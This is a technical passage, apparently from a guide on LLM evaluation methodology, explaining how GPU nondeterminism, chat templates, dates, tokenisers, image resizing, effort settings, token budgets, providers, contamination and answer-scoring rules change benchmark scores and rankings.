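Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison on three types of NVIDIA GPU with three models and four benchmarks. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different greedy outputs on at least two GPU types. Even on the same GPU, up to 25% of paired runs differed. LayerCast reduced the differences between GPU types to at most 0.51% of problems. Higher precision makes near-ties rarer, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in precision cuts the number of changed tokens to a tenth and never eliminates them.

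Their own method also calculates in FP32, but it fixes the order of addition for most of the model's computation on every type of GPU. Outputs matched across all three types in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other, the output text differed for one problem, but the final answer was the same. The method was 1.2 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

Outputs can differ between machines because of the prompt as well as numerical differences. The standard chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the system prompt, so runs on different days may send the model different text. Before Cooper and colleagues held the date constant, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to diverge between GPUs only because of the date.

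### Repeatable outputs and precise estimates

"Reproducible" can refer to any of several properties, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the others:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Identical repeated output | The same request returns the same text every time on one system |
| Same score on rerun | The number of correct answers hardly changes, even if individual answers do |
| Same result on other hardware | Someone with different GPUs gets the same output or score |
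| Precise estimate of ability | The score is close to what the model would get on all questions of the same kind |

A benchmark score can stay nearly the same even when the outputs change. On MATH500, nearly every output from the reasoning model differed between BF16 configurations, but accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 point. Sampled answers can vary even more without much effect on the score. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B a large set of general-knowledge questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The model chose the same option in at least nine of the ten runs on only 25% of the questions. Its accuracy still had a standard deviation of just 0.5 points, because gains and losses on different questions nearly cancelled out.

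Evaluators can estimate the stability of a score without deterministic software. Blackwell and colleagues recommend repeating the benchmark n times and calculating a prediction interval, the range likely to contain the average of another n runs. If the average so far is x̄ and the standard deviation between runs is s, the interval is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\, s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 4.3 for three runs at the 95% level. On their questions about compass directions, three runs at temperature zero with a fixed seed were usually enough for an interval no more than 1 point wide. This measures how well the score repeats on those questions, not how the model would do on others.

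Deterministic software can also make an arbitrary result look more certain than it is. On AIME 2024, two evaluators who each fixed the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the order of addition, but chose different settings, could each get the same score on every run and still differ from each other by 20 points. Yuan and colleagues recommend that evaluators with enough compute sample several times and report the average with error bars, and that those doing a single greedy run use FP32.

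Even a score that is the same on every machine is an uncertain estimate of ability, because it depends on which items the test includes. If a model answers 75% of a 198-item test correctly and its outputs never change, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/198), or about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 69% to 81%, and rerunning the test would not narrow it.

Deterministic software doesn't reduce the standard error if the average score stays at 75%. Suppose scores from ordinary software varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A single run would have a total standard error of 3.1 points, and averaging many runs would lower it to 2.9. Deterministic software leaves it at 3.1 because each borderline item is either right on every run or wrong on every run, as in Miller's example of greedy decoding. Using four times as many items would halve the error.

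## What identical prompts and settings leave uncontrolled

Deterministic software can make one model's output repeatable, but it doesn't ensure that two models do the same task. Even when an evaluator sends both models the same characters, software wraps the text in markers, splits it into tokens and may shrink any images before the models process them. The models can also differ in how long they reason, how much they are allowed to write and their training data. Any of these can help one model more than another, even when the prompt is the same.

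### Chat templates

Omitting the chat template can lower a conversational model's scores. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested three models on judging job applications, with and without their own templates:

| Model | Validity score, plain text | Validity score, chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.622 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.321 | 0.551 |
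| Gemma-2-2B | 0.287 | 0.576 |

All three models scored higher with the template, and the two smaller ones swapped ranks. The template also made the Llama models' decisions more consistent when only the presentation of a résumé changed, but made Gemma's less consistent.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compared the two formats on 200 mathematics questions and found instead that the template lowered accuracy on all six models, usually by a substantial amount. Those prompts contained one solved example, which a model can continue in plain text, so the result may not carry over to zero-shot prompts.

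Evaluators who run open-weight models can apply or omit the chat template and report which they did. With an API, the provider normally applies the template on its server, where outside evaluators can't see or change it.

### System messages and hidden dates

A model may read a system message even when the evaluator doesn't send one. According to *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), the chat templates of the Qwen2.5 models include a default system prompt, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 do not specify one. An evaluator who sends only a user message to Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 therefore gives them different instructions. Replacing the default with a shared system message isn't neutral either, since models tended to follow instructions best with their default.

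For some models, simply having a system prompt makes a large difference. When Desai and colleagues had the small model Phi-3.5-mini classify online comments zero-shot, their program could read almost none of its replies as answers without a system prompt, but nearly all of them with one.

Some templates and services also insert the current date, as Llama 3.2's template does. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine open-weight models with dates from throughout 2024 and held everything else constant. The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice benchmarks and 7.8 points on GSM8K. On MMLU, changing the date from 26 to 27 June moved GPT-OSS 120B from second place to first.

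These gaps are between the best and worst dates in a year, so they overstate how much testing on an arbitrary day is likely to shift a score. If scores were normally distributed across dates, the best and worst of 365 would be about six standard deviations apart, so the date would typically shift a score by roughly 0.4 points on multiple choice and 1.3 on GSM8K.

No date was generally better than another. A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. In the score decomposition, the date's effect is nearly all interaction between date and model, so giving every model the same date makes a run repeatable but doesn't make the comparison fairer.

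Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the template, or fixing it and reporting it. Evaluators can't do either for GPT-5.1, because OpenAI's server inserts the date. Over one week in December 2025, the model's GPQA score varied by up to 4 points from day to day, with the temperature at zero and reasoning turned off. Two runs on the same day always gave the same score. The date is the likely cause, although any other overnight change on the server would produce the same pattern. Evaluators can reduce the effect by spreading runs over several days.

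### Tokenisers

Each model family has its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. In Llama 3.1, "D" and "D" with a space before it are different tokens. A harness that compares the probabilities of answer letters after "Answer:" uses one or the other, depending on whether it counts the space as part of the prompt or the answer.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested this choice on 15 models. Attaching the space to the letter raised every model's zero-shot MMLU score, but by anything from 0.1 to 2.5 points. That was enough to change the leader:

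| | Space in the prompt | Space attached to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points on HellaSwag. Whether the space was tokenised together with the option label made no difference to Llama 3.1 8B when the labels were digits, because its tokeniser always separates a digit from the space before it. The choice also mattered much less when the model reasoned in writing before answering.

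Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities can control this, but the choice is often made in harness code that few readers of a paper will check. Tokenisers also affect output limits, since 1,000 tokens hold more text for some models than others.

### Image resizing

Services have size limits for images and handle large ones differently. Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, worked out what several models receive when an evaluator sends a photo of 4000 × 3000 pixels:

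| Service and setting | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2212 × 1659 pixels |
| Earlier Claude models | 1270 × 952 pixels |
| Gemini, default | 1,064 tokens, with detail equivalent to a photo about 2,300 pixels wide |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, default | The full photo |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, "high" | 1824 × 1368 pixels |

OpenAI's "high" setting gives these two models less detail than the default. However, the default rejects very large images, such as a 7680 × 4320 photo, instead of shrinking them.

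The effect on a benchmark can be dramatic. Vohra and Xu asked 601 questions about small objects in large photos. They sent each photo whole, then repeated the questions with an overview and up to nine overlapping tiles cut from the original:

| Model | Whole photo | Overview and tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% |

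GPT-6.1 Sol is last by 17 points in the first column and narrowly first in the second. In the first, OpenAI's default rejected the photo for 215 questions, which the study counted as wrong. Sol scored 79.0% on the other 386. The tiles used in the second column also do more than undo the resizing. They added 5.3 points for Sonnet even on photos that Claude had received at full size, perhaps because a small object fills more of a tile.

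Benchmarks without tiny details are less sensitive to image size. In *MM-OptBench* (2026), a test of turning illustrated problems into mathematical models, shrinking the images to 80% of their width and height left average accuracy about the same (16.8%, against 16.1% at full size). Shrinking them to 40% lowered it to 11.0%.

Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* gives Claude's image limits and explains how to make the service return an error instead of shrinking an image. An evaluator who wants all models to receive the same pixels can shrink every image beforehand to a size that no service will change, but this removes detail that some models could have used.

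### Reasoning effort

Many services let users set how much a model reasons before it answers, and a harness that omits the setting gets the default, which can differ between models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that omits the effort setting runs at high effort on Claude Opus 5 and at medium effort on Opus 5.5. If an evaluation script omits the setting, changing only the model name from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 therefore also lowers the effort.

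A protocol that turns reasoning off can't include Opus 5.5, which always reasons and returns an error if a request tries to disable thinking. Opus 5 allows thinking to be disabled at effort levels up to high. Explicitly setting both models to "high" is better than relying on defaults, but it doesn't equalise them, as Anthropic notes that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same setting.

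The labels mean even less across companies. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests models on data-analysis work, lists several that have fewer distinct levels than their settings suggest:

| Model | Labels that select the same level |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Medium and high |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Low, medium and high |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max | High and extra-high |

The amount of reasoning also varies between models at the same setting. In *TaxoBench* (2026), Grok-4 used an average of 924 reasoning tokens at the high setting, while Qwen3.8-Max used 12,797. The lowest setting did not always turn reasoning off.

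Changing the effort level can alter the gap between two models more than most prompt changes do. *CaveBench* (2026) tested OpenAI's Sol and Google's Gemini on 200 six-step questions about physical devices shown in images. Going from low to high effort raised Sol's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%, widening the gap from 44 points to 66. In *Argo-Bench*, raising effort from high to extra-high added 1.9 to 11.5 points to the scores of the GPT-6 and Claude models.

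More effort doesn't always improve scores. On one particle-physics analysis in *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored at most 11% of the expert reference at low effort and much more at medium. At maximum effort, it cost about twice as much as at the default and scored no higher, although three runs per level were too few to rule out a moderate gain.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) ranks each model at its own best effort level and warns that a gap between models can therefore reflect effort as well as capability. Comparing models at the same named level has the same weakness, because the same name can mean different amounts of effort for different models. Evaluators can at least set the effort explicitly and publish it with the average number of reasoning tokens. They also need to recheck the setting over time, because providers can change what they do when a request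 omits it, as *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out.

### Output budgets

Reasoning usually counts towards the output budget, so the same limit restricts a model that reasons at length more than one that answers briefly. Let F(b) be the share of replies that finish within a budget of b tokens. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) separates the accuracy of finished replies, α_c, from that of replies the limit cuts off, α_t. The model's score is then

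$$\text{accuracy}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + (1-F(b))\,\alpha_t$$

With a 512-token limit on GSM8K, accuracy was 99.0% for finished replies and 31.8% for those cut off. Some of that difference is because easier questions need fewer tokens.

In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), every model could use up to 4,096 tokens on GPQA. That limit cut off Qwen-3 32B on 59.7% of the items and LLaMA-3.3 70B on 0.5%. If all cut-off replies count as wrong, Qwen-3 32B cannot score above 40.3%, regardless of its scientific knowledge.

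The number of tokens a model needs for a reply varies widely. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) ran six models with practically no limit on reply length, and the average reply ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini-3-Flash to 18,099 for Qwen-3.6-Plus. Under tighter limits, the models with shorter replies tended to lose less accuracy.

Even a high token limit may be too low for a hard benchmark. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used a limit of 32,768 tokens, and fewer than 1% of replies reached it on MATH-500. On AIME, 7% to 11% of replies from the four reasoning models reached it, and 0.3% to 7% of replies from the other models.

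Tight limits can also produce findings that don't hold up. An earlier study reported that adding random, irrelevant documents to a prompt could help models answer questions. It gave a chat-tuned Llama 2 model its instructions as plain text and stopped every reply after 15 tokens. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect under those conditions in *The Powerless Noise*. The effect weakened substantially for Llama 3 and vanished for several other recent models when they used chat templates, dropped the demand for very short answers and allowed 100 tokens.

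Evaluators can control the token limit on replies fairly cheaply, because they pay for the tokens a model uses, not for the limit itself. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In a second experiment with 1,319 answers, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved nothing, but the average reply grew by only 2.9 tokens. It is sensible to raise the limit until replies stop hitting it, and to report how many, if any, still do.

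### Providers and agent software

Many companies run the same open-weight models, and their services don't always return the same quality of answer. Epoch AI tested five open models on GPQA-Diamond through various providers and averaged four runs of each. Scores depended on the provider for every model, by amounts that varied from model to model. It traced the problems to several causes:

| Problem | What happened | What an evaluator can do |
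|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | The provider refused requests that came too fast | Slow down and resend them |
| Cut-off or empty replies | Replies ended early although they had not reached the limit | Check for unfinished replies and change provider |
| Lower token limits | Some providers stopped at fewer tokens than they advertised, and others openly offered too few for the model | Compare reply lengths with the requested limit |
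| Lost effort setting | Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning effort for gpt-oss through OpenRouter, so all three levels performed alike | Check that higher effort uses more tokens |

Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then scored those that still failed as wrong, although it normally reruns them for its public leaderboard. Some of the differences therefore reflect how reliable a service was, and an evaluator could remove them by rerunning failed requests. Shortened replies and ignored settings are more troubling because they don't produce an error. Providers also had more trouble with the newer GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, so the problem is worst when interest in a new model is highest.

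These problems don't mean published scores are generally wrong. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond results for eight leading models with published figures, seven of which the developers had reported. None of the gaps was statistically significant, and the largest was 2.8 points. However, with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the comparison could have missed gaps of about 4 points.

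For tasks that involve tools, scores also depend on the scaffold, as Epoch AI found on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI also cites two developers' figures on the effect of changing only the API format. OpenAI reports up to 3% better results on SWE-bench Verified with its newer Responses format. MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, which simulates customer service, between its own format and the common one that most providers support. A harness that uses the common format for every model treats them identically but may handicap some. Whether to adapt the harness to each model depends partly on the purpose of the comparison.

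### API scores and chatbot scores

Most benchmark scores come from APIs, but most people use chatbots through a website or app. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and to the closest matching models through the APIs. They ran seven systems five times on nine benchmarks, with a fresh chat for each question and memory switched off.

All seven systems were less accurate through their websites than through the API, by 3.4 points on average. The websites were also less consistent, with two runs on the same question both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

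Rankings also changed between the API and the website. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% on the website. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%. Ordinary noise could reorder scores that close, so the choice of API or website probably doesn't explain all of the low correlation.

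Changing the API's settings did not close the gap. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts that people had circulated as the chatbots' own, the average size of the gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These averages are larger than 3.4 because they ignore direction, and the website did better in some cases. Changing the temperature had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one case.

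The cause of the difference is unclear. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and an outsider can't verify that a website and an API run the same version of a model. Anyone who wants to know how a chatbot performs has to test the chatbot itself, although providers' terms may restrict automated use.

### Training on the benchmark and its format

Some of what separates two models happened before the evaluation began. A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers in its training data, which researchers call contamination. Suppose it has memorised a share c of the answers and gets a share p of the other items right. Its score is

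$$c + (1-c)\,p = p + c\,(1-p)$$

If a fraction c of the test answers leaked, a model with true accuracy p gains c(1 − p), so a weaker model gains more from the same leak. With 10% of the answers leaked, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would gain 5 percentage points and one at 90% would gain 1. Contamination therefore distorts a comparison even when every model has memorised the same items.

One way to check whether a model saw the test questions during training is to search the training data. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* took its questions from a quiz website and found only 214 mentions of that site in FineWeb2, a 20-terabyte public collection of web text. This suggests limited exposure, but copies of the questions elsewhere might not name the site, and many developers don't release their training data.

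Another way is to write new questions. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. If the new problems had simply been harder, the leading models' scores should have fallen noticeably too.

A model can also score higher because it was trained on the same type of question, even if its training data included none of the benchmark's items. *Training on the Test Task* (2024), by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt, found that newer base models beat older ones on MMLU and GSM8K even when both had used similar amounts of computing power in training. When the researchers gave every model the same additional training on relevant tasks before testing, the newer models' advantage largely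 disappeared. This suggests that much of their advantage came from similar training they had already received.

Question format also mattered. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had little advantage when the harness scored each option as a continuation of the text, but a clear one when the researchers rewrote the items as lettered multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard such practice as cheating. Someone who needs a model to answer multiple-choice questions may welcome it, but it misleads a reader who takes the score as a measure of scientific knowledge.

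No prompt or temperature setting removes these differences, because they are already in the models' weights. Greedy decoding will return a memorised answer at least as reliably as sampling. Rewording a question may make its answer harder to recall, but may not prevent recall. Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the differences either, since the average includes whatever the model gained from its training. In the score decomposition, that gain is part of the model effect, which the shared prompt was meant to isolate.

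Giving every model the same extra training evens out their practice, but evaluators can do this only with models they can train. The scores then apply to the retrained models, which may rank differently from the ones people use.

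## Reading an answer from probabilities or from text

A harness can use likelihood scoring, which reads a model's choice from its probabilities for the permitted answers, or it can let the model write a reply and have a program search it for an answer. The choice of method can favour one model over another, as it did with the newer models on ARC and HellaSwag, and it changed which model came first in Parupudi's fragility grid.

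### Probabilities of letters and of whole options

The quickest form of likelihood scoring looks only at letters. The prompt x lists the options and ends with something like "Answer:", and the harness picks the letter with the highest probability of coming next:

$$\arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell \mid x)$$

The harness can also score the full text of each option. If option i consists of Lᵢ tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the ones before it:

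$$P(y_i \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{L_i} P(y_i^j \mid x, y_i^1, \ldots, y_i^{j-1})$$

Each extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so long options tend to lose. Length normalisation compensates by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities:

$$\arg\max_i \; \frac{1}{L_i} \sum_{j=1}^{L_i} \log P(y_i^j \mid x, y_i^1, \ldots, y_i^{j-1})$$

The three rules can choose three different options. These are invented probabilities for the photosynthesis question, where carbon dioxide is correct. The last column converts the average logarithm back into a probability per token, which leaves the order unchanged:

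| Option | Letter | Full text | Full text, per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. oxygen | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| B. carbon dioxide | 30% | 14.3% | 37.7% |
| C. nitrogen | 38% | 5% | 5% |
| D. helium | 4% | 1% | 1% |

Nitrogen scores highest by letter, oxygen by full text, and carbon dioxide by normalised text. "Carbon" has a probability of 15%, and "dioxide" has 95% after "carbon", so the full text scores 14.3% and the normalised score is the square root of that, 37.7%. Normalisation gives the right answer here because the second token raises the average, but "dioxide" is nearly certain after "carbon" in many contexts, so its probability shows little about photosynthesis. The number of tokens in an option also depends on the tokeniser, so the correction can differ between models.

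Normalisation raises scores on some benchmarks and lowers them on others. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models zero-shot with several scoring rules. For the largest GPT-3 model, normalising raised the HellaSwag score from 57.6% to 77.2% but lowered the score on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC, from 73.5% to 67.0%.

### The MMLU discrepancy of 2023

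In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, noticed that LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. The company that ran the leaderboard explained why in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* Three public programs implemented MMLU, and each used a different rule to read the answer. The original program compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM, from Stanford, had the model generate a letter. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness, which at the time compared the probabilities of whole options, each consisting of the letter and its text. Some of the results were:

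| Model | Letter probabilities | Generated letter | Whole-option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B came first with whole-option scoring and third with the other two rules. Whole-option scoring raised the scores of the weakest models but lowered those of the strongest by up to 15 points. Falcon-7B did no better than guessing when it had to pick a letter, perhaps because it could not reliably connect a letter with the option beside it. For a strong model, the letter probably carries most of the useful information, and the tokens that follow it in a long option add noise.

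The prompts also differed slightly, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. All three programs put five solved examples in the prompt. These probably account for the close agreement between letter probabilities and generated letters, because after five single-letter answers a model will usually produce another letter. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose most likely next token is "Zygote". If the correct letter is the most likely of the four, the original program gives the model a point, but HELM gives none because the generated text is "Zygote". A zero-shot prompt has no solved examples to prevent this mismatch.

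EleutherAI then adopted the original method in its harness, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. Hugging Face later archived the leaderboard after evaluating more than 11,000 models.

### Several wordings of one answer

Full-text scoring can also fail when a model gives most of its probability to a different wording of the right answer. In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", a rare phrase, so "puddle" can score higher. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition, because all possible wordings share a total probability of 1.

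Their correction divides each option's probability by the probability it would have without the question:

$$\arg\max_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{P(y_i \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here x_domain is a short neutral text such as "? the answer is:". Suppose the probability after this text is 2% for "oxygen" and 0.5% for "carbon dioxide". The photosynthesis question makes "oxygen" 10 times as likely and "carbon dioxide" 28.5 times as likely, so this rule selects carbon dioxide. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* finds that the options can influence a model's choice more than the question does, and proposes another score with a similar aim.

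The correction raised the score of the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered its score on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 53.5%. A GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 42.8% on OpenBookQA with the correction, higher than the largest model scored without it. Those two scores use different scoring rules, so comparing them would rank the models in the wrong order.

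Competition cannot always change the choice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that it cannot do so if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two:

$$1 - \sum_i P(y_i \mid x) \;<\; P(y_{\text{top}} \mid x) - P(y_{\text{second}} \mid x)$$

In the invented example, the option texts leave about 60% of the probability for other wordings, and the top two options are only 6 points apart, so competition from those wordings could have kept carbon dioxide from ranking first. The letters leave only 3%, which is less than the 8-point gap between the top two, so the model's choice of C needs another explanation. As the paper's title indicates, moving more probability onto the options doesn't reliably fix wrong answers.

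### When the first token is not the answer

Letter scoring assumes that the model is about to write its answer. A conversational model may be about to write "Sure" or a refusal instead. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared letter probabilities with written replies for six such models. Their zero-shot MMLU prompt asked for a single letter, and a trained classifier read the replies:

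| Model | Items where the two methods disagree | Accuracy, written reply | Accuracy, letter probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

All six models ranked in the same order under both methods, but the gaps between their scores changed. Mistral-7B v0.1 led Llama-2-13B by 4 points on written replies and by 11 on letter probabilities. Mixtral's average score barely changed, even though its choice differed between methods on one item in 11.

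On survey questions about public issues, letter probabilities and written answers disagreed up to 66% of the time. When one prompt included a dummy example of the format that ended in "Answer: C", Llama-2-70B chose C about 85% of the time by letter probabilities, while its written answers were spread more evenly. The follow-up *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less when the researchers altered the prompts, except with a Mistral model whose first tokens and written answers usually agreed.

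A valid option letter at the start of a reply may not be the model's answer. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which letter scoring can count as a choice of A. They instead start the model's reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and compare the letter probabilities after that. This raised Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score from 33.9% to 72.1%, moving it from last of eight models to second, and Qwen-2-7B's from 68.9% to 69.1%. However, it lowered Gemma-7B's score on a test of moral decisions from 77.5% to 64.3%.

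An evaluator can check for this problem without knowing the right answers. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of the permitted answers' first tokens. They call this sum the option mass and treat a median below 0.5 as a warning. Their test prompt quotes a multiple-choice item, including its instruction to answer with a letter, then asks how many of 100 readers would get it right. The permitted answers are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave almost all its probability to "A", because it was about to answer the quoted item. The five permitted answers had a total probability of about 5 in a trillion, but the harness rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, which made them look like an ordinary forecast.

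Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at separating items that the reader got right from those it got wrong. Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" made them better than chance, though still weak. A score can still be useful when option mass is low. In another of Guo and colleagues' tests, the words "True" and "False" had a tiny combined probability, but comparing their probabilities still gave some indication of whether the model's answer was correct. An evaluator who finds a low option mass should look at what the model writes.

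Evaluators can always get probabilities from open-weight models that they run themselves. Proprietary services don't always provide them. GPT-5.4, for example, provides them only with reasoning turned off. Full-text scoring requires more from a service than letter scoring does, because the service must return probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies as well as for tokens that the model generates. When a model reasons before answering, its first token is part of the reasoning, so the probabilities for that token are weak evidence of the final answer.

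### Searching a written reply

Written replies avoid these problems but leave the harness to find the answer. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, asks the model to finish with "the answer is" and a letter. Its program then tries several rules in order:

1. Find "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J, with or without brackets.
2. Find "Answer:" followed by such a letter.
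3. Take the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone.
4. Choose an option at random.

Rules like these are easy to fool. Each of the following invented replies to the photosynthesis question gives the right answer, B:

| Reply | Rule | Letter read |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is Carbon dioxide." | A letter after "answer is" | C |
| "You might think the answer is A, but plants give that gas off. The answer is B." | First letter after "answer is" | A |
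| "Carbon dioxide. A plant uses it to make sugar." | Last capital letter standing alone | A |

MMLU-Pro's own pattern misreads the first reply because it doesn't check that the letter is a whole word. The pronoun "I" can cause a similar error on a benchmark with ten options, because the ninth option is I. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of APIs with chatbot websites, the first pattern takes whatever letter follows "answer" and a space, so as printed it would read "The answer is B" as I, from the first letter of "is". The mistake probably did little harm, since the study used its patterns only when a language model had failed to extract an answer.

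Taking the last match would correctly read the second reply in the table, but it would misread "The answer is B. For the gas that plants give off, the answer is A." The last match suits models that reason first, since they usually state their conclusion at the end, but models that answer first may go on to discuss the other options. Using the same rule for every model can therefore favour one style over another, as a shared prompt can.

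Evaluators differ in how they handle replies that contain more than one possible answer. *SEPAL* (2026), a study of models working together, takes the last match of the most explicit kind of pattern it finds. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), which covers medical benchmarks, returns an error if a reply contains several candidate answers or conflicting signals. One of *SEPAL*'s rules for yes-or-no questions proved too narrow during development. *SEPAL* had stored the raw replies, so it could correct the rule and rescore every affected reply without running the models again.

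How often the main pattern works also varies by model. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, adapted the MMLU-Pro rules for replies that repeat the full text of an option instead of its letter. They tested 13 open models, each with its developer's recommended sampling settings where available. The main pattern caught more than 95% of replies for ten of the models, but not for the other three:

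| Model | "Answer is" | "Answer:" | Option text elsewhere | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.8% | 1.9% | 8.2% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.8% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 9.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.8% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Nowak and colleagues read some of the DeepSeek replies and found that the failures came mainly from formatting, such as missing spaces. If a harness used only the main pattern and counted every other reply as wrong, the first DeepSeek model could score at most 72.8%, even if all its answers were correct. These rates count every match, even if the pattern did not extract the answer the model intended.

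### Checking patterns against human readers

To find out whether a pattern picks the right answer, someone has to read the replies. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, ran eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks at temperature zero. They read 1,000 replies by hand and compared their readings with two automatic methods, one based on first-token probabilities and the other on the first match among 18 patterns. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the results were:

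| Method | Prompt specifies an answer format | Prompt leaves the format open |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 97.9 | 90.7 |
| First-token probabilities | 94.1 | 74.7 |

Specifying a format helped both methods, and patterns were closer to the human readings with or without one. Even at an agreement of 97.9, the remaining errors can matter when models are a point or two apart, especially if most of the errors affect one model.

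The method used to extract answers from a model's replies can change its score and rank. On zero-shot OpenBookQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.0% and ranked fourth when pattern matching extracted its answers, but scored 85.2% and ranked first with xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. Extraction models make mistakes too, so the higher score isn't necessarily the right one, but an 8-point gap is a good reason to read some of the replies.

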